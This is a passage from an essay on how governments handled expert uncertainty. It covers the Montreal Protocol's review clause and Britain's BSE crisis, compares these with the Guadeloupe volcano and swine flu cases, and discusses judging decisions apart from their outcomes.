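A compromise between bargaining positions isn't necessarily right, and this one was too weak. Chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere even if every country had complied. But the treaty also required its members to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. A two-thirds majority could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided the countries in that majority accounted for at least half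 of all members' consumption of them. The new limits would bind every member.

Two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the scientists who had flown over Antarctica announced results that strongly implicated chlorine in the ozone loss there. In 1988 another panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern mid-latitudes, where far more people live. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

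The clause allowing later revision helped because countries could agree on a first step without agreeing on how serious the problem was. It also helped that relatively few companies made CFCs, that they could develop substitutes, and that American producers wanted their foreign rivals to face the same rules. The clause would probably have achieved less if the substitutes had been much more expensive.

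### British beef, 1988 to 1996

In November 1986 British government vets identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). It spread mainly through feed containing the remains of infected animals. In 1988 ministers asked a group of scientists led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood to assess the danger.

Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. It gave no numerical probability. It was optimistic mainly because people had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for centuries without apparent harm. But it warned that the consequences would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong. A few outsiders were much more worried. In 1990 the microbiologist Richard Lacey called for the slaughter of every infected herd.

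The government took precautions that made sense even if the risk to people was small. In 1988 it banned the suspect feed and ordered the destruction of sick cattle, and in November 1989 it banned from human food the organs most likely to be infectious. Although it was guarding against the possibility that the optimists were wrong, it spoke publicly as if they were certainly right. In May 1990, after a cat had died of a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

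A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk was remote. But they were so afraid of causing an irrational panic that they repeated the Southwood group's conclusion as if it were established fact, and seldom mentioned the warning that came with it. They also kept citing the group's report after new evidence, such as the cat, had weakened its reasoning.

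The reassurance made the precautions less effective. Slaughterhouse workers and feed producers who kept hearing that beef was safe had little reason to think that lives depended on the rules. Some feed mills kept contaminating cattle feed with banned material meant for pigs and poultry, and it later emerged that an amount the size of a peppercorn could infect a cow. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

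On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned British beef exports, and Britain slaughtered millions of cattle. The new form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

The pessimists weren't fully right, since some had feared hundreds of thousands of deaths. More honest statements from ministers could have prevented the public's sense of betrayal, though they wouldn't have saved everyone, because many of the victims had probably eaten infected meat before the 1989 ban. Phillips concluded that a government earns trust by being open about uncertainty, and that it shouldn't play down the importance of a precaution because the risk is unproven.

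### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Whose view prevailed | Plan for changing course | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guadeloupe | The most worried experts on the island | No agreed conditions for return | No magmatic eruption |
| Swine flu | An apparent consensus | No trigger for starting or stopping vaccination | No pandemic |
| Ozone | A compromise between governments | Reviews at least every four years | The danger was real, and governments tightened the controls |
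| BSE | The optimistic majority in public, with precautions in practice | New precautions, but the same public message | The danger was real, and 178 people died |

In three of the cases, officials expressed much more certainty than their experts had. The prefect and Mathews exaggerated the danger, while British ministers exaggerated the safety. Vague language made this easier, because the meaning of phrases like "strong possibility" and "most unlikely" can change a lot before anybody notices. If Tomblin's 12.5% had been kept in the advice, someone might have asked the prefect how he arrived at 99.99%.

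The experts who most doubted the chosen policy had little influence at the crucial moment. Tazieff was abroad, Alexander wasn't at the White House, and Lacey was outside the official committees. This made their colleagues' agreement look stronger than it was, though it doesn't mean the doubters were right.

The ozone negotiators did best at planning for new evidence, but one success can't prove that review clauses work. The case also differed from the others in its timescale. Ozone loss builds up over decades, so governments had time to correct a first measure that was too weak, whereas the prefect might have had only a few days.

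These cases can't show how often governments should side with the pessimists either. Two of the dangers were real and two never materialised, but we can't infer from this how often warnings come true, because people remember such cases for their drama. A decision to ignore a warning that came to nothing rarely leads to an inquiry. Hindsight also biases the evidence. The American flu experts, for example, recalled their private odds after the pandemic had failed to appear, when it was more comfortable to remember having said 2% than 50%.

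### Judging a decision apart from its outcome

The fact that the volcano didn't produce magma doesn't show that Tazieff was right, because Tomblin's estimate of 12.5% also made a large eruption unlikely. If Tazieff had put the chance at zero, the outcome would favour his estimate over Tomblin's by a factor of only about 1.14, and over the later estimate of 40% by about 1.7. The outcome is strong evidence against the prefect's figure, because it was 10,000 times as likely on Tazieff's view as on the prefect's.

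It is fairer to judge a decision by whether it suited the evidence available at the time, and then to imagine that events had gone the other way. If La Soufrière had erupted in September, people would have praised the prefect for saving thousands of lives, even though he would have made the same decision to evacuate with the same mistaken report of fresh glass behind it.

Even if swine flu had returned and made Ford's decision to order the vaccine look wise, the programme would still have been badly designed. Vaccinations began in October, whereas the deadly phase of the 1918 pandemic had begun in August, and there was only enough vaccine suitable for children to protect about one child in twelve. The faults that Alexander's question might have exposed would have mattered more in a pandemic.

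The Southwood group's 1989 judgment that the risk to people from BSE was remote may have been reasonable, but ministers claimed more certainty than their scientists had given them. That would still have been true if BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, but few would then remember the minister's beefburger as a mistake, and ministers would have had less reason to stop exaggerating their scientists' certainty the next time.
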